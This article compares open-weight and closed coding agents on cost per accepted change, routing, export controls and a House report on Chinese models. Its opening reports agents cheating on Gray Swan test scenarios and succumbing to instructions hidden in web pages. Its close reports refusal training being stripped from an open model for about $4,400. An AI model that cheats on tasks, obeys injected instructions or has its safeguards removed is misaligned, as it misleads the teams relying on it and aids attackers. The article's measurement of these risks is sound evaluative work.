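| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

All four open-weight models in the tracker cheated much more often than the leading closed ones. They include models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But two closed models cheated more often than any of the four, so a closed model is not automatically safer. The estimates are also quite uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, though even its upper end is well below the best open model's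 16.6 percent.

Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates probably overstate how often agents would cheat on ordinary tickets. Suppose one ticket in ten has a tempting shortcut. An agent that takes it 20 percent of the time would cheat on one ticket in 50, and one that takes it 4 percent of the time would cheat on one in 250. A 30-task trial could easily include no cheating by either agent, so a team should check for it throughout the pilot even if the first trial finds none.

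A trial on a team's own tickets also won't show how an agent responds to an attack. Gray Swan tested this by hiding instructions in material that agents read while working, such as web pages. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for the closed Gemini 4 Argon. A team whose agents read web pages or bug reports from strangers should include a few such instructions in its trial.

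## Working out the cost of each accepted change

For each accepted change, a team pays for the tokens used and the time spent checking the result, including on failed attempts. The usual argument for open models is that they are cheap. In September 2026, Mozilla placed an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price, but that figure compares only list prices per million tokens.

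### What a token costs and how many a task takes

Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists developers' prices and the date each was checked. The table gives prices per million tokens and uses Moonshot's launch price for Kimi. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. It costs much less than new input.

| Model | Type | New input | Cached input | Output | Date |
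|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10 | – | $50 | October 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | November 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | October 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | October 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | – | $10 | October |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | October 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | Open | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | October 2 |
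| Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | Closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | October 12 |

Open models are not always cheaper, even by this measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, and Haiku 5.5 is cheaper than DeepSeek for new input and output. Prices also change often. DeepSeek halves its rates outside peak hours, but in August it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model.

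The number of tokens varies even more than the price. In June, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5. But it used about 43,000 output tokens per task in the tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. About 37,000 of the 43,000 were for reasoning rather than the answer. Output cost about 19 cents of the roughly 46 cents per task, so more than half the cost was for input.

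*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8 percent of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. A revised version (2026), with 12 sets of tasks, raised this to 32 percent. The main cause of these reversals was the amount of reasoning, and 70 percent of them disappeared when its cost was left out. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had a list price 40 percent lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's but cost almost eight times as much in total, $290 against $37. It was still much cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, at $768.

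Most of those tasks were single questions. In agentic coding, input tokens drive the cost, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), because the harness sends the conversation back to the model at every step. The price of cached input can therefore matter more than the prices of new input and output, which are the two usually announced. In one set of coding tests, GLM-5.3 used 17.7 million tokens per task, and 97 percent of its input came from the cache. At 26 cents per million tokens, cached input accounts for about $4.50 of the $5.41 cost per task. Cached input is cheaper with Claude Fable 5.2 than with GLM-5.3, although new input costs almost six times as much.

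### Whether closed models at medium effort are cheaper

In June, Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per task of any model at its level of intelligence. This contradicts the developer Theo Browne's claim that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both cheaper and smarter at medium effort. But the firm's tests covered much more than coding. Amplifying reports that on the firm's separate coding index, GPT-5.5 cost $4.33 per task at very high effort and $2.21 at medium, where its score was only five points lower. Browne was right that the effort setting matters a great deal, but without a GLM-5.2 result on the coding index, these figures don't show whether he was right about GLM-5.2.

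The evidence for newer models is clearer. These results come from the November version of the coding index, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. OpenCode* and *Claude Code vs. Kimi Code CLI*.

| Model and effort | Type | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | Closed | 56 | $44.22 | 132 | 24.0 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, very high | Closed | 58 | $15.47 | 53 | 9.8 million |
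| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | Closed | 53 | $2.89 | 15 | 1.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Closed | 53 | $5.12 | 25 | 4.7 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | Closed | 49 | $1.20 | 12 | 1.0 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, medium | Closed | 45 | $0.57 | 8 | 2.3 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, maximum | Open | 49 | $2.94 | 42 | 8.9 million |
| GLM-5.3, maximum | Open | 40 | $5.41 | 53 | 17.7 million |

Browne's claim holds for the successors of the models he named. GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort beat GLM-5.3 by five points for about a tenth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort tied with Kimi for less than half the cost and in just over a quarter of the time. A buyer who compared Kimi only with Fable 5.2 at very high effort would have concluded that the open model cost a fifth as much.

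Both open models ran at maximum effort and might also be cheaper at a lower setting. GLM-5.3 ran in OpenCode rather than Z.ai's own harness, but even if a better harness halved its cost, it would still cost more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort.

DeepSeek's models are the best evidence that open models can be cheap in practice. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests agents in conversations with simulated users, reports an average cost per task of 4.3 yuan for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 170 yuan for Claude Opus 5 and 264 yuan for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek cost the least even though it made more than twice as many requests as either closed model.

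The cost advantage of open-weight models is less certain against cheap closed models. In *XRepoSkill* (2026), a DeepSeek model cost 13 cents per issue on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 9 cents for a low-priced GPT model, but on DeepSWE, DeepSeek cost 15 cents and GPT 39. According to AInauten's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE*, the inference provider Together AI found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 4.8 times as many problems per dollar as GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Luna's first-attempt solve rate was 14 percentage points higher, so which model is cheaper depends on what a failed attempt costs.

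### The formula and the break-even point

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, it takes two attempts on average to get a correct answer. For paid software work, the cost of an attempt should include review:

cost per accepted change = (token cost + review cost) / acceptance rate

This calculation assumes someone reviews every attempt and the agent retries after each rejection. The acceptance rate and review time come from the team's own trial.

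Take some invented numbers. A closed model uses $5 of tokens per attempt, and reviewers accept 80 percent of its changes. An open model uses $1 of tokens. A review takes 15 minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, or $22.50. The closed model costs

($5 + $22.50) / 0.80 = $34.38

per accepted change. The open model costs $23.50 per attempt, so it breaks even if reviewers accept 23.50 / 34.38, or 68 percent, of its changes. Its tokens are 80 percent cheaper, but it can afford to be only 12 points worse.

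If automated checks do most of the work and cut the cost of review to $3, the closed model costs $10 per accepted change. The open model costs $4 per attempt and breaks even at 40 percent. In general,

break-even rate = closed model's acceptance rate × (open token cost + review cost) / (closed token cost + review cost)

| Review cost per attempt | Closed model's cost per accepted change | Open model breaks even at |
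|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.25 | 16% |
| $3 | $10.00 | 40% |
| $10 | $18.75 | 59% |
| $22.50 | $34.38 | 68% |
| $60 | $81.25 | 75% |

"Good enough" can now be expressed as a minimum acceptance rate, which differs between teams using the same two models. An open model with an acceptance rate of 60 percent saves money for a team whose tests catch nearly everything, but wastes money for a team where a senior engineer has to read each change for 40 minutes. A team can lower its minimum by writing better tests, without waiting for a better model.

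Developers' time matters so much because most companies still spend much less on tokens than on developers. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of agents' software work, cites a Gartner forecast in which nearly a quarter of technology leaders reported spending $200 to $500 per developer per month on tokens. At $90 an hour, 15 extra minutes of review every working day would cost about $470 a month. Roughly 6 percent were spending more than $2,000 per developer, and they have much more to gain from cheaper tokens.

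Long tasks can also justify a switch. The UserSWE costs are $24 for Opus 5 and 60 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at about seven yuan to the dollar. If each review cost $22.50 and reviewers accepted 80 percent of Opus's changes, DeepSeek would break even if they accepted about 39 percent of its changes.

FrontierCode, one of the three tests in the coding index, is the best published substitute for an acceptance rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, its graders judge whether a maintainer would merge a change. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 22 and GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort scored 40, although their overall index scores were equal. A change that fails an essential check gets zero and any other gets 70 to 100 percent, so between 22 and 31 percent of Kimi's attempts passed, compared with 40 to 57 percent of Astra's. If a review costs $22.50 and token costs match the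 average for the whole index, each accepted change would cost at least $81 with Kimi and at most $59 with Astra. Both costs would be lower on easier work, but Kimi is more expensive for changes like these.

### When a retry doesn't help

The assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first is optimistic, since models often fail the same task repeatedly. Many teams would instead have a developer take over after one failure. The cost per finished change is then

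token cost + review cost + (1 − acceptance rate) × cost of doing it by hand

If doing a task by hand costs $90, the closed model in the example costs $45.50 per finished change, including the tasks developers complete by hand. The open model then breaks even at 76 percent instead of 68.

Cheaper review doesn't lower this threshold, because the team reviews one attempt per task whichever model it uses, so the review cost cancels out. The open model saves $4 in tokens per task and each extra failure costs $90, so the savings cover at most 4.4 extra failures per hundred tasks. The 40 percent threshold therefore applies only if the agent can retry cheaply and has a real chance of succeeding when it does.

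Token costs also vary from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive run of a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. A team should therefore average over many attempts before putting a figure into either formula.

### Missed defects and waiting time

Defects that appear only after release add to the cost of each accepted change. The expected addition is the share of accepted changes that have one, multiplied by the average cost of such a defect.

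Suppose reviewers accept 75 percent of the open model's changes, each review costs $22.50, and rejected changes are retried. Each accepted change then costs $31.33, about $3 less than the closed model's. Now suppose an escaped defect costs $500 on average, and that 2 percent of the closed model's accepted changes contain one, compared with 3 percent of the open model's. Defects add $10 to the cost of each accepted change from the closed model and $15 to the open model's, so the closed model becomes cheaper, at $44.38 compared with $46.33. The open model's saving would disappear if its defect rate were just over half a percentage point higher than the closed model's.

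A team would need thousands of changes to measure a difference that small. It can still estimate what a defect would cost and check how much the result depends on that estimate. Extra defects hardly matter if they are layout mistakes on an internal page, but they could outweigh every other cost if they affect the tax calculation in an online shop. Automated checks save less than they appear to if they let through mistakes that a human reviewer would have caught. They can also be expensive. In UserSWE, the AI judge typically cost 72 yuan (about $10) per task when DeepSeek was the agent, many times what DeepSeek itself cost.

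Waiting time is easier to measure. Kimi took 42 minutes per task and GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort took 12. Developers usually do something else while an agent works, but switching between jobs takes time, and sometimes they can't continue without the result. If a tenth of the wait is lost and a developer's time is worth $90 an hour, a 42-minute run costs $6.30 and a 12-minute run $1.80. Adding these amounts to the invented example with $22.50 reviews and retries raises the open model's break-even rate from 68 to 81 percent, so it would have to be more reliable than the closed model to be worth using.

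Waiting can also add to the cost of a closed model, as when Fable 5.2 takes more than two hours at maximum effort. Waiting costs almost nothing when a job runs overnight, so a slow, cheap model is better suited to those jobs. Anthropic charges twice as much for new input and output in Fable 5.2's fast mode. If that doubled the whole cost of a $2.89 task, saving a $90-an-hour developer two minutes would cover the extra charge.

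### Subscriptions

Many developers pay a flat monthly fee instead of paying per token. Amplifying's *Compare Coding Agents* lists individual Claude and ChatGPT plans at $20 to $200 a month. At June's per-token prices, a $20 plan paid for itself after four or five tasks. Z.ai's most expensive plan cost $160 a month, according to Mowshowitz.

For a subscriber, the token cost in the formula is the monthly fee divided by the number of attempts that month. A developer who made 200 attempts a month on a $200 plan would pay $1 per attempt. At that price, the closed model's tokens in the example would cost no more than the open model's, and the open model would need to match the closed model's 80 percent acceptance rate. A heavy user of a closed model's subscription therefore has little to gain from an open model's low price per token.

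It is hard to tell how many attempts a plan allows because limits depend on the model, the speed and the length of the conversation. Amplifying warns that an allowance is not a fixed number of tokens. A developer who reaches the limit may have to pay the full price per token for further work, or wait.

### Running the model on rented or owned hardware

A company that hosts an open model pays for hardware by the hour instead of paying by the token. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research center imec, gives the cost of running 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks on Nvidia H200 processors rented at $4.54 an hour each. Qwen3.8 27B ran on one processor and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, on four.

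| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Hardware cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Codex | 31 of 64 | About $9 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Code | 33 of 64 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 of 64 | $22.80 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 of 64 | $45.00 | $1.41 |

The researchers estimate that the same workload would cost around $98 at Anthropic's token prices. Using Claude Code instead of Codex nearly doubled the cost of running GLM-5.3-Flash without solving more tasks. With a third harness, Pi, one or two agents repeatedly got stuck and ran until a four-hour limit stopped them. The published costs for Pi exclude those runs, but a company would have to pay for them.

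These costs also apply only if the processors are busy the whole time. One H200 rented around the clock costs about $3,300 a month, and four cost about $13,300. At Anthropic's price of roughly $1.53 per task, a team would need about 2,200 tasks a month to save money with Qwen on one H200, or 8,700 with GLM-5.3-Flash on four. A team with less work could rent the hardware for a few hours each night and run its tasks together.

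The largest models must handle far more tasks before running them on dedicated servers saves money. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so even a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least ten of them. Two servers with eight processors each would cost around $53,000 a month at the same rate, about the same as 18,000 tasks at $2.94 each through Moonshot's own service. The $53,000 doesn't include paying anyone to maintain the servers, which might not be fast enough to handle that many tasks in a month.

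Once a company has paid for its own hardware, an extra task costs little more than electricity, but review costs the same as before. In the example with $22.50 reviews, the open model's break-even rate would fall only from 68 percent to 65 percent if its tokens were free.

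## Deciding which work needs the frontier model

When people review every change, a low price is a weak reason to give an open model all of a team's work, but it can be a good reason to give it some. The share depends largely on how much a slightly more capable model is worth to the team.

### Paying for the best or for good enough

Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (June 2026) that people who depend on coding agents "will always pay more for the best" because they get more done with it, and said he would pay $2,000 a month himself. The arithmetic supports him when developers are expensive. If a better model saves a $90-an-hour developer ten more minutes every working day, that time is worth about $315 a month, more than the $200 that the top individual Claude and ChatGPT plans cost.

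Lambert doesn't expect the premium to disappear if models become clever enough for everything, because the labs could then compete on speed. Closed labs also design the model, harness and hardware setup to work together, while an open model has to run in many different setups. He compares switching to buying an Android phone instead of an iPhone, which saves money but brings many small annoyances.

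On the opposing view, ability beyond what a job needs is worth little. If a model already fixes the shop's tax bug correctly, a more capable model can't improve the result. Once an open model can do the job, any inference provider can sell it, and because the weights are identical, providers compete mainly on price. This pushes the price toward the cost of running the hardware, so a closed lab must charge less or lose the job. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that AI models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' profit margins, but they are less pessimistic about the labs themselves.

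Prices support only part of this argument. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90 percent less than closed models of the same intelligence. But closed labs don't seem to have cut their prices to match. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much and that the gap had not measurably narrowed since 2023. That comparison does not hold ability constant, so closed labs may have kept the gap open by releasing better models.

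Lambert accepts much of the opposing view for narrow, repetitive work, where he expects companies to find an open model that is good enough and keep using it. The two sides disagree about whether coding reaches a point where a more capable model stops helping. Extra capability eventually stops helping with a task like fixing a tax calculation, but it may keep helping with designing a better product.

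In June, Mowshowitz raised a third possibility, that a strong open model like GLM-5.2 could be the wrong choice for both easy and hard tasks. Cheaper open models could do the easy ones, and buyers would usually want the best model available for the hard ones. He wondered how anyone would know which tasks suited GLM-5.2 best, if there were any.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Open models already handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Their share of tokens was about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report. By early June 2026 it was 69.1 percent, according to the investor Tunguz. In October, the three most-used models were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

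These figures are weak evidence about the average company. People use OpenRouter because it lets them switch models easily, and its data excludes work done through a Claude Code subscription. Free offers also inflate the counts, as Dataconomy notes in its report on an earlier MiniMax model. Most importantly, tokens vary in value. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models took over. In August, Tunguz calculated that the average token on OpenRouter cost about a fortieth as much as one from Claude Fable 5 and came from a model with about 77 percent of the frontier's score.

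Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes token counts and spending for its AI Gateway, which passes requests from customers' applications to the models they choose. The table combines data from two Vercel publications, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), with later data from two news reports, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

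| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Latest figure, reported October 19 | Over 70% | – |

Spending here means tokens multiplied by list prices, so it ignores discounts. Vercel's customers also change models unusually quickly. Switching takes one line of code, and *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating this gateway as the whole market.

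According to Cloutier and colleagues, the large inference provider Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That is about twice as much as all the agents on OpenRouter use, so demand for open models goes well beyond people who like to experiment. This figure doesn't show how much of the work was coding.

The best recent estimate for companies as a whole comes from *2026* (2026), a November report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It puts open models at 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. The labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion. The labs' share of spending on coding tools therefore rose from less than a quarter to about 70 percent in the same year that open models became much better at coding.

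So far, Lambert is right about where the money goes. Habit can't fully explain the spending, because Anthropic still collected more than 80 percent of what was spent on coding agents in July through Vercel's gateway, where switching models takes one line of code. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens that month, so plenty of coding work was going to a cheap model. But spending shows only what buyers were willing to pay. Lambert himself thinks many companies are forcing agents on employees who get very little out of them, and that investors' money is subsidizing tokens.

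### Whether GLM-5.2 set off an explosion in use

Lambert had predicted that use of open models would explode once one matched Opus 4.5 at a low price. The OpenRouter data can't test this, because open models already had more than two-thirds of the tokens there before GLM-5.2 came out. On Vercel, much of the increase between April and June came from DeepSeek rather than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek went from under 1 percent of all tokens to 22.6 percent, mostly with far cheaper models.

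July is better evidence. The gateway's total volume grew by 59 percent, so tokens going to open models roughly doubled in a month, and spending on them about tripled. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in open models' share of spending. Kimi K3 was on sale for only half of July, and most of its use was new rather than taken from older Kimi models.

The prediction therefore looks right for use on this gateway, though K3 and DeepSeek contributed to the result along with GLM-5.2. The usage also shows demand for GLM-5.2 and K3 in the middle of the market. Customers paid over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for them, which they had no reason to do if DeepSeek was good enough for the same work. Mowshowitz's concern is harder to dismiss for the models on sale in November, when GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort beat GLM-5.3 on coding tests at a tenth of the cost.

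### Splitting work between models

Buyers can use different models for different tasks. In July, the software company Databricks tested coding agents on tasks from its own codebase of several million lines. The best-value choices included open models as well as models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so no single supplier was best at every price. GLM-5.2 could handle tasks even in the hardest group. Mathur, Zhou and colleagues write in *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway* that much everyday work, such as changing a setting, editing a single file or fixing a well-defined bug, did not need the most expensive models. They claim that choosing a model for each task cuts costs by over 30 percent, but Databricks sells the product that chooses the model.

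The choice of model depends on more than a task's difficulty. An open model can suit a hard task with thorough tests, because failures show up immediately. An easy-looking change to how a shop stores customers' payment details may need the best model and a careful reviewer. The frontier model is also the better starting point for long jobs, unfamiliar libraries and bugs with no obvious cause.

A developer or a program can pick a model for each task before work begins. A router can instead choose a model for every request the agent makes, but Databricks explains that this can waste money because the new model has no cached copy of the conversation. If an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context with an open model, moving it to Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.60 for new input, compared with 4 cents if Fable had already cached it. One such switch is acceptable, but a router that kept switching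 back and forth could easily spend more than it saved.

The third way is to let a frontier model run the job and give parts of it to subagents, helpers that each start with their own short conversation. Switching a subagent to a cheaper model loses little cached text, so it adds little cost. Databricks (2026) says its router has switched models only for subagents since November 5. A commenter on the investment newsletter Clouded Judgement had been trying a similar arrangement for coding and found the open models "quite good."

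### One week of work at the online shop

Suppose the online shop's developers have 45 changes to make this week, plus 2,000 automatic error reports to sort by cause. The open model uses as many tokens as the frontier model, at a fifth of the price. When a reviewer rejects a change, a developer makes the change by hand. All the figures are invented, and they leave out waiting time and defects that reviewers miss. In each pair of figures, the open model's comes first.

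| Work | Number | Tokens | Review | By hand | Accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 20 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $7.50 | $45 | 92% / 94% | $11.60 / $12.70 |
| Library updates with good tests | 15 | $1 / $5 | $4.50 | $60 | 88% / 92% | $12.70 / $14.30 |
| New features | 8 | $3 / $15 | $30 | $360 | 70% / 82% | $141 / $110 |
| Redesigns | 2 | $10 / $50 | $90 | $1,440 | 35% / 60% | $1,036 / $716 |
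| Sorting error reports | 2,000 | $0.03 / $0.15 | None | – | Equally accurate | $0.03 / $0.15 |

Using the frontier model for everything costs $3,079, compared with $3,683 for the open model. The cheapest simple split, at $2,793, gives features and redesigns to the frontier model and the rest to the open one. That is $286 less than using only the frontier model, and $240 of the saving comes from the error reports. Splitting the other work saves little, because people's time costs much more than tokens. A cheap closed model might sort the error reports just as well.

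With this split, the open model processes about two-thirds of the tokens but accounts for 28 percent of the token bill. Many teams making similarly sensible choices could explain why open models have a large share of tokens on Vercel but a small share of spending.

Giving a small fix to the frontier model wastes $1.10, while giving a redesign to the open model costs an extra $320 on average, more than the whole week's saving. The frontier model is therefore the safer choice when a developer can't tell how hard a task is.

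Escalation, where the open model goes first and the frontier model tries whatever reviewers reject, changes the answer for features. Suppose reviewers would accept both models' work on 67 of every 100 features, only the open model's on 3 and only the frontier model's on 15. Escalation then lowers the average cost of a feature from $110 to about $101, which saves another $74 a week. For redesigns, escalation costs slightly more than going straight to the frontier model, because the open model fails so often and each failure takes an hour of review.

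Even for redesigns, trying the open model first would save about $48 each if tests rejected every bad attempt before anyone read it, again assuming that the frontier model can fix some of the failures. A team should usually escalate after one rejected attempt, or sooner if the agent keeps failing the same test. It should also give the frontier model a short account of what went wrong, since GLM-5.2's success with the custom error pages suggests that a failed attempt can help the next model.

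### When access to a model stops

Ability and cost don't matter if a team can't use the model. The export controls of June 2026 kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. When it came back, its daily use on Vercel's gateway returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. This suggests that some customers may not return after a restriction ends, but it doesn't prove that early users had left for good, because few teams can have tried the model in the three days before the controls.

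One argument for open models is that they are insurance against such restrictions. A company that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep using them as long as it has the hardware, or a provider willing to run them. In June, however, most buyers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so a second closed supplier would have been enough insurance for them.

Keeping an open model ready as insurance is worth more to a company that could lose all its closed models at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American export controls, so a foreign customer can't remove that risk by using two of them. Making the week's 45 changes would cost the shop $7,560 by hand and $3,623 with only the open model, so having it ready would save almost $4,000 for each week without the closed models.

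Keeping an open model ready is fairly cheap. A quarterly 30-task trial would cost about $700, at $1 in tokens and $22.50 in review per attempt. A team that already gives its routine work to an open model gets much of this testing for free and finds out early if its provider is unreliable.

Lambert expects another kind of restriction, with closed labs giving priority to more profitable products and releasing their best models later to customers who pay per token, partly to make distillation harder. A team that uses Claude Code might hardly notice, but one with its own harness might have to wait for the best models.

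### The House investigation of Chinese models

Restrictions could also affect open models. On November 20, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had begun investigating in April (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they wanted to know, among other things, whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

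The report has three main examples, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes in detail:

- **Airbnb** runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a provider's servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model of its own in the coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.
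- **DoorDash** told investigators that it had authorized 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs.

The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs argue that models could be even harder to remove, since companies can copy, modify and rename them.

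DoorDash's answers suggest the comparison is only partly right. It said replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could replace most others almost immediately. Models used for coding agents should usually be in the second group, because they write code but don't become part of the finished product. A company that has trained its own version of an open model, as Anysphere did, has more work to redo when it switches models.

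The chairs make twelve recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models and to create a standard for recording where a model came from. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it."

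None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and said that companies will always ignore security to save money up front. In July, the chairs had acknowledged better reasons for using Chinese models. Their letter to DoorDash recognized that these models can offer competitive ability, lower costs and more customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

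As of early December, the recommendations had not become requirements, but a company that does federal contract work should still plan for them, for instance by testing Amazon's Ergo alongside a Chinese model. It should also ask its suppliers which models their tools use, since a Cursor customer could have been using a Moonshot model without knowing it.

### Hosting, licenses and security

Where a company's code goes depends on who runs the model, not who made it. A team that uses Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own service sends its code to a Chinese company. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out that Chinese law requires such companies to give security authorities technical support on request. A team can avoid this by running the same weights on an American or European provider, or keep its code inside the company by running them in-house. Companies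 normally can't run closed models in-house, so an open model may be the only choice for code that must stay there, even if it is clearly worse.

The license for each new version is worth checking. The House report says that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep using the copy it has but might not get the next version. That would be a minor problem unless its work comes to require a more capable model, in which case it would be serious.

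A model run in-house can still write unsafe code. The letter to Airbnb cites research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked flaws in code written by DeepSeek to politically sensitive terms in the prompt. A trial on ordinary tickets would probably miss these flaws, because few mention politics. Teams should scan code from any agent for security flaws, and a company whose product deals with politically sensitive topics should include them in its tests.

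Open models also help attackers. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, someone spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest open model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The report also describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model in a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Using only Claude instead of GLM would not make a bank less exposed to such attacks.
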